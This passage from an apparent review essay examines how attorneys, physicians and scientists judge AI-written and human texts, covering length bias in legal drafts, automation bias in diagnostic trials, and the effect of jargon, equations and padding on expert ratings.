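The attorneys alternated between two methods. On one task, an attorney saw a draft from each level and chose the better one in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. On the next, the attorney scored three drafts one at a time against a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria. No attorney used both methods on the same task, so their choices couldn't influence their scores the way they may have in Elhassan and colleagues' data on clinicians.

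| | Pairwise votes | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, attorneys pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

Chance would give 50% in the second row, where a tie between two rubric scores counts as half. The pairwise votes look much better in the third row because pooling cancels scattered errors. Each task had about 17 votes on each pair of levels. If each vote independently has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, the majority will match it about 93% of the time. The pooled votes actually matched it for 91% of the pairs of levels.

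Two attorneys who judged the same task and the same two levels agreed 55.3% of the time. If their votes were independent, they would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²), so there is no sign that particular tasks misled the attorneys as a group. But the two nearly always saw different drafts, so we can't tell from these figures whether a particular draft would have misled most attorneys. Pooling votes also doesn't cancel an error that attorneys make on every task, such as favouring length.

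### Reversing the lengths

The draft meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, and excellent drafts were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer draft would have matched the intended order far more often than the attorneys did. Still, the votes alone can't show whether the attorneys were responding to quality or length.

For the follow-up, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent draft from each pair and had the same model write a new version of its weaker rival, with a target length of:

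target = 2 × length of the excellent draft − length of the original rival

If the excellent draft has 1,500 words and its rival had 750, the target for the new rival is 2,250, which would make it longer by the same 750 words. The instructions still asked for the lower level of quality. The researchers accepted the first complete draft that came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent one. If a draft missed, they adjusted the requested word count and tried again. Twelve of the original attorneys then judged 300 pairs they had judged before, with the new rival in place of the old one.

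| Pair | Judgements | Excellent draft won, before | Excellent draft won, after | Drop in points (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

Yang and colleagues divide the excellent drafts' original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. In percentage points:

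before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

Half the difference between the two win rates gives the part associated with length, L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points. That is about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the excellent drafts originally beat chance. The average of the two rates, less 50, gives Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points, so the excellent draft would win 57% of the time if both drafts were equally long. With only 12 attorneys, the share associated with length could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

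The calculation assumes that being longer helps a draft exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the new rival differs from the old one only in length. It also assumes that attorneys voted no less carefully the second time. No control group judged the original pairs again, so more haphazard voting could explain some of the drop, though it would pull the win rate towards 50% but not below it.

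### Bias, thoroughness or a different draft

A model that has to write three times as many words may add useful analysis or padding, and either would change the draft's quality. If better content in the new rival drafts accounts for 10 points of the 26.7-point drop, L is only (26.7 − 10) / 2, or about 8 points, and length accounts for 41% of the original advantage. If padding instead made the new rivals worse and gave the excellent drafts 5 points, L is about 16 points and length accounts for 78%. The 66% estimate therefore depends on one set of assumptions, and Yang and colleagues say that it doesn't separate bias from substance.

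Attorneys, like physicians, have good reason to value thoroughness, since missing a change-of-control clause in a contract review can seriously harm the client. But the longer drafts may not have been much more thorough. When GPT-5.4 scored the original drafts against the rubrics, excellent drafts earned an average of 10.3 points and intermediate ones 9.4, about 10% more for twice the length. Excellent drafts also lost more points in deductions, 3.0 compared with 1.9, so their overall scores were slightly lower. These scores come from only one model, but they suggest that much of the extra text added little that the rubrics rewarded.

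The speed of the votes fits the idea that attorneys used length as a shortcut. In half the pairs, the drafts differed by about 600 words or more. Reading a 600-word draft and a 1,200-word draft takes about seven minutes. The attorneys took less than two, so even allowing for each draft appearing in two pairs, many probably skimmed. But slower evaluations matched the intended order more often than faster ones (70.8% against 64.9%). The intended order almost always favored the longer draft, so attorneys who took longer also chose the longer draft more often, which means haste alone doesn't explain the preference.

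Experts favour longer answers even when the answers take less than a minute to read. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contract law professors made 2,918 choices between answers to students' questions, without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written each one. The answers were typically about 90 words long. Length was the only measured feature that clearly raised an answer's chances of being chosen, with a coefficient of 0.634. If the other measured features were equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 65% of the time. This is only a correlation, so the longer answers may also have been better.

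Hou and colleagues found that the preference for length on SciArena disappeared once they held content constant. A comparable test for attorneys would pad a draft without adding legal content. Until someone runs that test, the reversal shows that attorneys can come to prefer a weaker draft when it is made longer, but not that they were wrong to change their minds.

### Assertiveness as part of "better"

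The instructions for one of the six qualities, "judgement", set how decisively the model should take positions and commit to conclusions where the material supported them. An excellent draft was therefore meant to sound surer of its conclusions than an intermediate one. If an attorney chose the excellent draft only because it sounded certain, the analysis would still count that vote as correct. The instructions for nuance have the opposite effect, since they call for exceptions and competing interpretations, but all six qualities rose and fell together in these drafts. Yang and colleagues also generated drafts that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, but only GPT-5.4 judged them.

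Salinas and colleagues offer more direct evidence on tone. They measured how confidently each answer was worded and found no significant effect on the professors' choices. The coefficient was 0.060, with a plausible range of −0.029 to 0.148. Even at the top of that range, an answer worded one standard deviation more confidently would win only 54% of the time. Contract law professors are well placed to ignore tone on first-year questions because they usually know the answer. The result doesn't show how they would judge a confident error in an unfamiliar field, or whether lay readers would have done worse.

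Two of the 40 questions in the professors' study rested on a false premise that a good answer would correct. The language models' answers beat the professors' on these two questions about as often as on the others, but two questions are too few to show whether the professors would have rejected an answer that went along with the student's mistake.

### Years of experience

In *JudgmentBench*, the most experienced attorneys matched the intended order least often.

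| Years in practice | Attorneys | Pairwise votes that matched | Rubric comparisons that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Attorneys with 20 years or more of experience chose the draft intended to be better only about 56% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with four to seven years. This doesn't show that the more experienced attorneys were worse judges, because the drafts intended to be better were also longer. They may have been less impressed by length, read less carefully, or disagreed with the model's idea of an excellent draft. The length test could help to decide between these explanations, but its published results aren't broken down by experience, and 12 attorneys would be too few for that.

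Yang and colleagues write that the advantage of pairwise votes over rubrics is more consistent among highly experienced attorneys. Their table offers little support for this, since the gap between the two methods is only 5 points among attorneys with at least 20 years of experience and almost 19 among those with four to seven. Neither pattern is reliable, because there were only seven attorneys in the most senior group and three in the most junior.

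People who are good at the work may not be good at judging it. Salinas et al. found no strong link between how well a professor's own answers did and how well that professor recognised colleagues' stronger answers.

### Rubrics in place of votes

Some researchers propose training language models on rubric scores instead of preferences, because a rubric records why an answer scored well and may be harder to satisfy with style. Yang and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite for evaluating legal work, with pairwise votes as the default and rubrics for cases where evaluators need to know why a draft did well or badly. They didn't train any models, so their results are only indirect evidence about the training proposal.

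The length test weakens their case. Pairwise votes matched the intended order 12.7 points more often than rubric scores did, and the length-related part of the votes' advantage was 13.3 points. These figures come from different sets of pairs, but they suggest that much of the gap could be due to length. A rubric that ignored length would do badly on this benchmark unless it could detect the remaining differences in quality, which seem to have been small.

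Two drafts compared on a single criterion of Harvey's rubrics received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. Excellent drafts scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%. One rubric, for finding the right form for a contested proxy statement, had only two criteria, so it could hardly separate several competent drafts. Attorneys who scored the same draft also agreed only moderately (0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement).

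In *SoK*, a review of legal grading, Nagl (2026) objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. Rubrics are also good at recording which issues an answer covers. Real answers differ in this respect, but these drafts improved or worsened on everything at once. Nagl recommends rubrics for legal assessment mainly because they give reasons that others can check. But they can miss what matters most. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a language model applied an examination committee's criteria to three model-written judgments and gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, scoring them 8 to 37.

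Rubrics don't necessarily stop graders from favoring longer answers either. Nagl notes that human graders give longer law exams higher marks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models scored medical answers against rubrics, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a score 0.59 points higher on one set of questions and up to 1.23 points higher on another.

Training on preference votes carries a clearer risk. After the reversal, the longer competing draft won 56.3% of the votes. Suppose that draft was the weaker one, and a model starts out equally likely to write either kind. Training on such votes with the optimisation strength used in earlier examples (β = 5) would make the model write the longer, weaker kind 78% of the time.

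Guha (2026) argues in *LegalBench2* that attorneys can reasonably disagree about quality, and collects pairwise preferences from several of them. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal training write a rubric, a program or language model scores the answers, and an annotator checks each resulting preference against the rubric. The dataset keeps only pairs on which the annotator and the automatic score agree. This should remove many careless labels, but both checks can miss an important error if the rubric omits it.

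## Physicians faced with wrong medical answers

Clinicians' votes on MOOVE and MedArena and attorneys' votes on legal drafts couldn't show how often experts accept wrong answers, because nobody had independently established which answers were wrong. Two other kinds of medical study come closer to measuring this. In one, lay people and physicians rate the same answers. In the other, researchers show physicians wrong advice and record whether it changes their diagnosis.

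### Lay readers and an early language model

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with 3 points for yes, 2 for maybe and 1 for no. Shekar and colleagues labelled an answer "low accuracy" if its total was 9 or less out of 12, and 44% of the answers fell in that group.

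Next, 96 lay participants each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

| Lay participants' ratings | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

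The participants rated the low-accuracy answers slightly below the high-accuracy ones, but no worse than the doctors' answers. One reason may be that they found the doctors' answers harder to follow (last row). Some of the doctors' answers were hasty notes with typing errors.

An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" without any physician calling it wrong, because three maybes and one yes give a score of 9, which is low enough for the label. The four physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers as well, and they scored the AI's significantly lower for accuracy, completeness and strength. Six other physicians rated the same material without knowing the source and found no significant difference on any of these measures.

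Either the informed physicians marked the AI down out of distrust, or the uninformed ones missed errors that a warning would have helped them find. The data can't show which, because different people did the two sets of ratings and there was no independent answer key. Without one, the physicians' ratings can't be used to check the physicians' own accuracy, a limitation that also applies to Hosking and colleagues' own labels.

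The two groups also used different scales. Lay participants said whether an answer was valid and how far they trusted it, while physicians judged accuracy, completeness and strength. Comparing an 87% validity rate among lay people with a 56% high-accuracy rate among physicians therefore doesn't show which group was more gullible. Only the direction of each group's preference is comparable. Lay people rated the AI's answers at least as highly as the doctors', and physicians who didn't know the source rated the two about equally.

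### Physicians and lay people on newer models

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated 90 answers to 30 posts from a medical forum. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every post, and the raters did not know which model had written which answer.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
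|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians told the models apart while lay people rated them all about equally good. The lay ratings fit this conclusion on trustworthiness, where the models differed by only 0.15 points, compared with 0.54 for the physicians' accuracy ratings. But trust and accuracy ratings measure different things, and a careful reader might trust three decent answers equally. Lay people separated the models by 0.71 points on actionability, meaning whether an answer gives clear steps to take. They also ranked the models in the same order on trust as the physicians did on accuracy.

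Correlations across individual answers partly avoid this problem because the two scales don't have to match. Lay trust rose with physician-rated accuracy for Gemini's answers (0.47) but hardly at all for Claude's (0.12) or ChatGPT's (0.03). Each correlation is based on only 30 answers, and agreement within each panel was modest (0.49 for physicians and 0.50 for lay raters, where 1 is perfect). With agreement this low, the correlation between the panels would reach only about 0.5 even if both were responding to exactly the same quality.

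Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete (correlations of −0.37 and −0.38). Training on ratings from lay people who reward easy reading could therefore push a model away from what physicians want. The study is a poor test of whether physicians catch errors, though, because there were few to catch. Physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings.

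### Patients and specialists in rheumatology

A Canadian study led by the rheumatologist Carrie Ye asked 17 patients and four rheumatologists to compare answers from Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, with answers that physicians had written for a public website. Some of the questions were the same for both groups. Neither group knew at first that the study involved AI, according to The Rheumatologist. The results are in The Medical Republic's *Rheuma patients fail to spot the bot*.

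| Scale of 1 to 10 | Patients: AI | Patients: physician | Rheumatologists: AI | Rheumatologists: physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7.12 | 7.52 | 5.52 | 8.76 |
| Readability | 7.90 | 7.80 | 7.85 | 8.75 |
| Accuracy | – | – | 6.48 | 9.08 |
| Share preferred | 45% | 55% | 15% | 85% |

Patients' preferences were unrelated to accuracy as the rheumatologists judged it. A reward model fitted to the patients' votes would score the physicians' answers about 0.2 points higher than the AI's, and one fitted to the rheumatologists' votes would score them 1.7 points higher. This is the largest gap between lay and specialist preferences in these rating studies.

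Knowledge of rheumatology may not fully explain why the rheumatologists preferred the physicians' answers. Those answers averaged 99 words and the AI's 69, so a preference for longer answers would have produced the same votes. The rheumatologists also guessed correctly which answer came from the AI 97% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 49% for patients. Some may have been responding to a colleague's familiar way of writing.

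Two other rheumatology studies found no such gap. In *ChatGPT4's proficiency in addressing patients' questions on systemic lupus erythematosus*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had patients and rheumatologists score answers on the same six scales, including scientific validity. Patients rated ChatGPT's and the specialists' answers as comparable on all six, while the rheumatologists rated ChatGPT's higher for satisfaction and empathy, by about half a point out of 10.

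Patients and physicians had nearly the same preferences when they judged newer models. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, asked 20 patients and five rheumatologists to rank answers from three language models and Google's AI Overview. Patients ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first 59% of the time, and rheumatologists did so 63% of the time. The rheumatologists also rated the answers as correct on the whole, with average scores between 1.2 and 2.0 on a scale where 1 is excellent. Specialist knowledge has little effect on rankings when hardly any answers are wrong, so the agreement doesn't show how either group would treat a plausible error.

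### Radiologists and less specialised physicians

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether specialisation protects physicians from wrong advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were accurate and two were deliberately wrong. Human experts had prepared all of them, but half the participants believed the suggestions came from an AI system and the other half believed they came from an experienced radiologist. Participants rated the advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

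Radiologists were better at recognizing bad advice, rating it a full point below accurate advice, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians. But wrong advice harmed their diagnoses about as much. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published shares and treat the reported drops in accuracy (40.1 and 37.5) as percentage points.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
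|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right on both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 50% | 62% |
| Wrong diagnoses when the advice was accurate | 10% | 25% |

The 12-point difference in the third row is relative resistance, and given sampling error, its true size could be anywhere from about 4 to 21 points. It falls far short of sufficient resistance, because specialists still got half of these cases wrong despite being trained to read this kind of image. Not all of those mistakes can be attributed to the advice, because some would have happened without it, and Gaube and colleagues had no unaided group to show how many.

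The radiologists rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but this belief had no significant effect on their diagnoses. Telling raters that an answer is machine-written may therefore lower their scores for correct and incorrect answers alike without helping them catch more errors.

Wrong advice also did the most harm on certain kinds of cases, such as those with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers of X-rays are known to miss things. Because the errors clustered in this way, pooling votes within a specialty may not cancel them. Physicians in both groups felt less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong, so asking raters how sure they are could help developers identify votes that need a second look.

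### A randomised trial with AI-trained physicians

Training in how language models fail might help where medical training doesn't. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Between June and August 2025, 44 of them diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They were free to consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. For 22 physicians chosen at random, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

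Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given accurate recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

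These averages include three cases on which both groups had sound advice. If the errors did no harm on those cases, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points comes entirely from the other three, where the gap would be about 29 points. First-choice accuracy would then have been roughly 62% when the recommendation was wrong. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably even larger.

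The comparison group had correct advice, though, rather than none, so a physician who spotted the error and ignored it would still have lacked the help that the other group received. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of being misled from the effect of handling a hard case without help. All the physicians had also taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, but any help it gave clearly wasn't enough.

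### Citations that seemed to support the wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' answers before showing them the AI's advice, so a changed mind can be distinguished from a mistake the physician would have made anyway. The study tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice of an AI system built on the model Llama-4 Scout, along with passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook. They marked whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own.

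Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the published counts include the outcomes of those decisions.

| The AI was wrong, and the physician | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| was right at first and judged a citation supportive | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| was right at first and judged no citation supportive | 25 | 23 (92%) |
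| was wrong at first | 44 | 0 |
| All | 92 | 31 (34%) |

Before seeing the AI's answer, the physicians were right in 48 of these 92 decisions (52%). Afterwards they were right in 34%. They kept 31 of their 48 right answers (64.6%, with a plausible range of 51.0 to 78.4%). When the AI agreed with a physician's right answer, the physician abandoned it only about 1% of the time, so having a second chance to think can't explain why they lost so many right answers here.

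The split by citation is large but imprecise. The 35% could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53%, and the 92% from 79 to 100%. It is also only an association, because physicians judged the citations after seeing the AI's answer, and those already starting to accept it may have read the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues call for experiments that vary answer correctness and citation quality separately.

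Even so, developers do ask raters to mark whether a passage supports a claim. In 23 of the 48 cases where these physicians had just given the right answer, they marked at least one passage as supporting a wrong one. The researchers had highlighted the relevant sentences, and they note that no source could have supported a wrong answer. Apparently, physicians often marked a passage as supporting an answer because it was about the right disease or drug. The researchers who voted on SciArena penalised unsupported citations on average, but they could still have missed many of them.

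### What changes when the physician is a rater

When a rater compares two answers that recommend different drugs, the disagreement is a warning. These physicians saw only one recommendation, so they had no such warning, and a rater has none either when both answers contain the same error. Deferring to the AI also can't help a rater choose between two answers that an AI wrote. In the dermatology study, deferring would have helped, since the AI was right in 87.5% of decisions and a physician who always copied it would have beaten the actual average of 82.6%. Some of the apparent gullibility in that study is therefore a sensible response to an adviser that is usually right.

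Raters also know that their job is to find fault. Chanda and colleagues' invitations didn't mention that some of the AI's answers would be wrong, and a warning might have made the physicians more suspicious. On the other hand, a rater has no patient to treat and will never learn that a vote was mistaken. Raters differ sharply in this from physicians in a clinic, but less from the physicians in these trials, who worked on written cases, exam questions and stored X-rays rather than treating patients.

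Gaube and colleagues' quality ratings are the closest measure to annotation, because participants judged the advice itself. Specialisation clearly helped on that measure. The same radiologists then gave wrong diagnoses in half the cases where the advice was wrong. Physicians' decisions may therefore understate how well they rate advice, since a physician can doubt advice enough to rate it lower but not enough to change a diagnosis.

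The problem of not having one's own answer applies more directly to expert raters. In the dermatology study, physicians working unaided were right 73% of the time when the AI was right but only 52% when it was wrong. Questions that a model gets wrong tend to be hard for physicians too, so expert raters are less likely to know the right answer when there is an error to catch.

A rough calculation shows how this could affect preference data. Suppose each wrong answer from a model is paired with a right one, and physicians know the right answer 52% of the time. If they always vote for the right answer when they know it and guess when they don't, it gets 76% of the votes. If they abandon the answer they know about 35% of the time, as the dermatology physicians did, it gets 58%. The true figure is probably between the two, since seeing the right answer should make it easier to stick with. About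 24% to 42% of the labels on these questions would then be wrong.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Having people commit to an answer first is the best-supported way to reduce reliance. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from lay participants to primary care physicians, on skin conditions with an AI that explained its diagnoses. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered lay participants' accuracy by about 21%. The physicians' accuracy held steady, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

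This is stronger evidence than the rating studies provide that physicians resist AI advice more than lay people do, because both groups did the same task with the same advice. But the physicians deferred noticeably more when they saw the AI's diagnosis before forming their own, especially when it came with an explanation. The account gives no figure for the size of this effect.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI disagreed. Participants in Gaube and colleagues' study saw the advice from the start and did badly, but the two studies' tasks differ too much to show how much the order mattered.

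Explanations are a less promising remedy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Jabbour's team found no statistically significant improvement when it showed clinicians how a biased model had reached its conclusion.

A developer could ask physicians to write down a diagnosis or a dose before reading the two answers they will compare. This would take longer, but it would show which votes came from physicians who already had the right answer, and the developer could give those votes more weight. The method suits questions with a definite answer. It is less useful for questions such as how best to explain a side effect to a frightened patient, because the physician has no comparable answer to write down in advance.

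## Scientists judging jargon, padding and agreement in human writing

Physicians who write down a diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice are harder to mislead, but they may then judge an answer more leniently if it agrees with their diagnosis. Some of the best evidence on this comes from experiments on human writing, such as abstracts, peer reviews and journal manuscripts. The researchers changed one cue and kept the rest of the text the same, which few studies of AI answers have done. Most of the readers rated one text at a time instead of choosing between two, so the effect sizes may not carry over to preference data.

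### Irrelevant neuroscience

For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who may not know it. The bad one only restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation. Readers rated how satisfying they found the explanations, from −3 to +3.

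The readers were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. It also made good explanations less satisfying to the experts. The class apparently did little to stop the irrelevant neuroscience from swaying the students, although 22 people are too few to be sure.

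*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) also reports an online study based on the same material. The researchers preregistered the study and collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people, who placed themselves on one of six levels of expertise. The last column of the table, calculated from the published regression, shows the factor by which the irrelevant neuroscience multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale, so 1 means no effect.

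| Level of expertise | People | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in those fields | 51 | 0.6 |

The regression fits a straight line through all six levels, so it can't show at which level protection begins. It does support the original finding that the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience fades with expertise, and may even reverse.

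The same experts were not significantly better than other readers at telling good explanations from bad ones. Across all readers, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Some experts with years in academia gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that explained nothing. Experts did much better in an earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues, cited by Väth and colleagues, where good explanations averaged 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. A developer who hired the neuroscientists from the later study would get labels that were less biased towards jargon but did not necessarily favour the better explanation.

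Other attempts to repeat the lay effect have had mixed results. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin covered 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild effect among laypeople. Several studies cited by Väth and colleagues, including *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that extra length alone doesn't explain it. But in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) tested a wider version of the claim, for example by adding irrelevant chemistry to an explanation of biology, and did not find the effect in three preregistered experiments. They suggest that it may be weaker than researchers thought, or changing over time. If lay readers no longer respond to some kinds of jargon, experts have no advantage over them in resisting those kinds.

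The choice of example matters too. Väth and colleagues also ran a classroom version with 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022, using only the finding about people's knowledge of facts. On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated the good explanation 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, so they penalised jargon much as the experts of 2008 had. In the online study, ratings varied about as much from one psychological finding to another as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment that uses one or two texts could mislead.

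### A meaningless equation

The neuroscientists were experts in the field the jargon came from. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested both readers trained in the field of the irrelevant material and readers who weren't. Through Mechanical Turk, he recruited 200 American adults who reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and paid them $0.50 for about five minutes' work. Each read two abstracts from respected journals and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among Torres Strait islanders, and the other was about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers.

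Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented an equation, adapted from a paper on reaction times, as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

| Field of degree | Readers | Extra points for the abstract with the equation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
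| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The ranges follow from the published averages and spreads. The equation raised ratings among readers from the humanities, social sciences and other fields such as education, but not among those from mathematics, science and technology. Too few medical readers took part to tell whether it raised their ratings.

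The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so readers from the humanities and social sciences were generally closer to the subject than the mathematicians and engineers, but this didn't protect them from being swayed by the equation. Practice in reading research didn't help either, since the equation swayed people who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Together with the neuroscience experiments, this suggests that readers need to know the field the impressive material comes from to resist it, and that knowing the subject of the text is not enough.

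This is still a conjecture. Eriksson points out that people with scientific degrees may differ from the others in ways besides their mathematical training, and the social scientists were not necessarily sociologists or anthropologists. No direct replication seems to have appeared. *Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014) made a similar claim, that trivial graphs and formulas make advertisements more persuasive, but it failed a replication in 2018.

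On average, the scientifically trained readers hardly marked an abstract down for including a nonsensical equation, even though the equation was a reason to do so. They may have skipped it. Experts who ignore a decorative formula in an AI's answer won't reward it, but their votes also won't teach a model to leave such formulas out.

Mathematical training may also protect readers against nonsense but not against valid mathematics that serves no purpose. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) includes an anecdote in which an experienced colleague advised one of its authors to add equations to a paper because reviewers tend to see them as a sign of technical depth, even when they are hard to decipher. Machine learning is a mathematical field, so those reviewers could presumably have recognised Eriksson's equation as meaningless.

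Developers face a practical difficulty because an AI's answer can gain authority from several fields at once. For example, an answer about employment law might include a regression result, and an employment lawyer is well placed to judge the law but not the statistics.

### Reviews padded with empty text

In Yang and colleagues' length test, the weaker legal drafts may have gained useful content as they got longer, so attorneys could have been voting for substance. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, avoided this problem in a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They lengthened ten reviews of submitted papers by hand without improving them. They turned the form's headings into introductory sentences, repeated the summary under strengths and weaknesses, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in words, and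 copied in the paper's abstract. The average review grew from 268 words to 755.

The judges were 334 reviewers and 124 meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. All had worked on other submissions at the conference and had published on topics similar to that of the paper they received, so they were domain experts. Each judge saw the paper and either the short or the padded version of one of its reviews, and rated the review from 1 to 7. The judges knew the study was about how people evaluate reviews, but not that it was testing the effect of length.

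The short reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29, a difference of 0.56 points (nearly 0.5 in the paper's summary). A randomly chosen judge of the padded version scores it higher than a randomly chosen judge of the short version does 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The effect was 0.58 points among reviewers and 0.39 among meta-reviewers, but with only 124 meta-reviewers, the difference between the two groups could be chance.

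Judges also scored four criteria on a five-point scale. Padding raised the score for coverage by 0.83 points, constructiveness by 0.37, substantiation by 0.31 and understanding by 0.25. A judge could argue that a review with more summary covers more of what the form asks for. The higher score for substantiation is harder to defend, because the padding contained no new evidence. Splitting a judgement into criteria, as a rubric does, didn't remove the effect of length.

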